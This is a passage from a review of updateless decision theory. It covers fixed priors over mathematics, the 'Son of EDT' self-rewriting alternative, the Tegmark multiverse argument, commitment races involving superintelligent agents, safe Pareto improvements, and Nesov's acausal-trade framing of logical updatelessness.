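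*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) goes further than Soto's reader and objects to keeping a fixed prior over observations as well as over theorems. It accepts consistency as a standard for rational agents until consistency interferes with learning. An agent with a bad enough prior may never discover its mistake, and holding its mathematical beliefs fixed adds to the danger, because one early error in mathematics could then misdirect it permanently. The post also asks how far back an agent should look for commitments it would have made. It reports a week of conversations with many updateless decision theorists that found no agreement.

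The post's alternative is what LessWrong users call "Son of EDT". An EDT agent uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future, and rewrites itself to follow that policy. If it foresees a logical mugging when it doesn't yet know the digit, it will turn itself into an agent that pays. If it first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money, it will refuse. But an EDT agent that can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation may do so while it knows almost nothing. This is also the danger in Kokotajlo's races. The post's hope is that the agent would have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself. A drawback the post acknowledges is that EDT does not tile, so the resulting agent might be hard to understand.

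One reader did not want to defend UDT as a whole, but thought it still drew strong support from the possibility that every mathematical structure exists as a world, which the physicist Max Tegmark calls the level 4 multiverse. The post's author gave such hypotheses a probability of about 33%, but suspected that taking them seriously was a mistake. Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports updatelessness only about observations. An agent that cares about all these worlds has a reason to pay when Omega tosses a coin, because the coin lands the other way in some of them. But the digits of pi are the same in every world, so the agent has no such reason to pay when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

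Nobody has found an accepted way out of commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) originally argued that an agent, such as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), can resist influence by not simulating others until it has committed. Within four days its author had found a potentially fatal flaw, and the remaining claim was that the method might keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published an agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Soto had mentioned such improvements as something one could safely teach an AI about to make a naive commitment.

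Nesov has suggested giving up a single policy that covers everything. He thinks of logical updatelessness as *acausal trade*, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by working out what the others would agree to. Suppose agent O knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, agent E "knows" that it is even, and agent U does not know. O has no reason of its own to consider E, which cannot exist. But U has to consider E, and O may have reasons to deal with U, so the three can negotiate an agreement about that one digit. Each agent then acts on whichever agreements apply to it.

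Such an agreement would let O pay Omega over one digit and use the rest of its mathematics freely, without needing a prior that covers every theorem. However, the agreement binds O only if O keeps listening to U, and O still needs a reason to listen when that costs $100. A related suggestion is that an agent could limit its updatelessness by leaving agreements with its less informed selves. But if O leaves every agreement that it has proved will cost it money, it makes the same choices as the agent that accepts every theorem.
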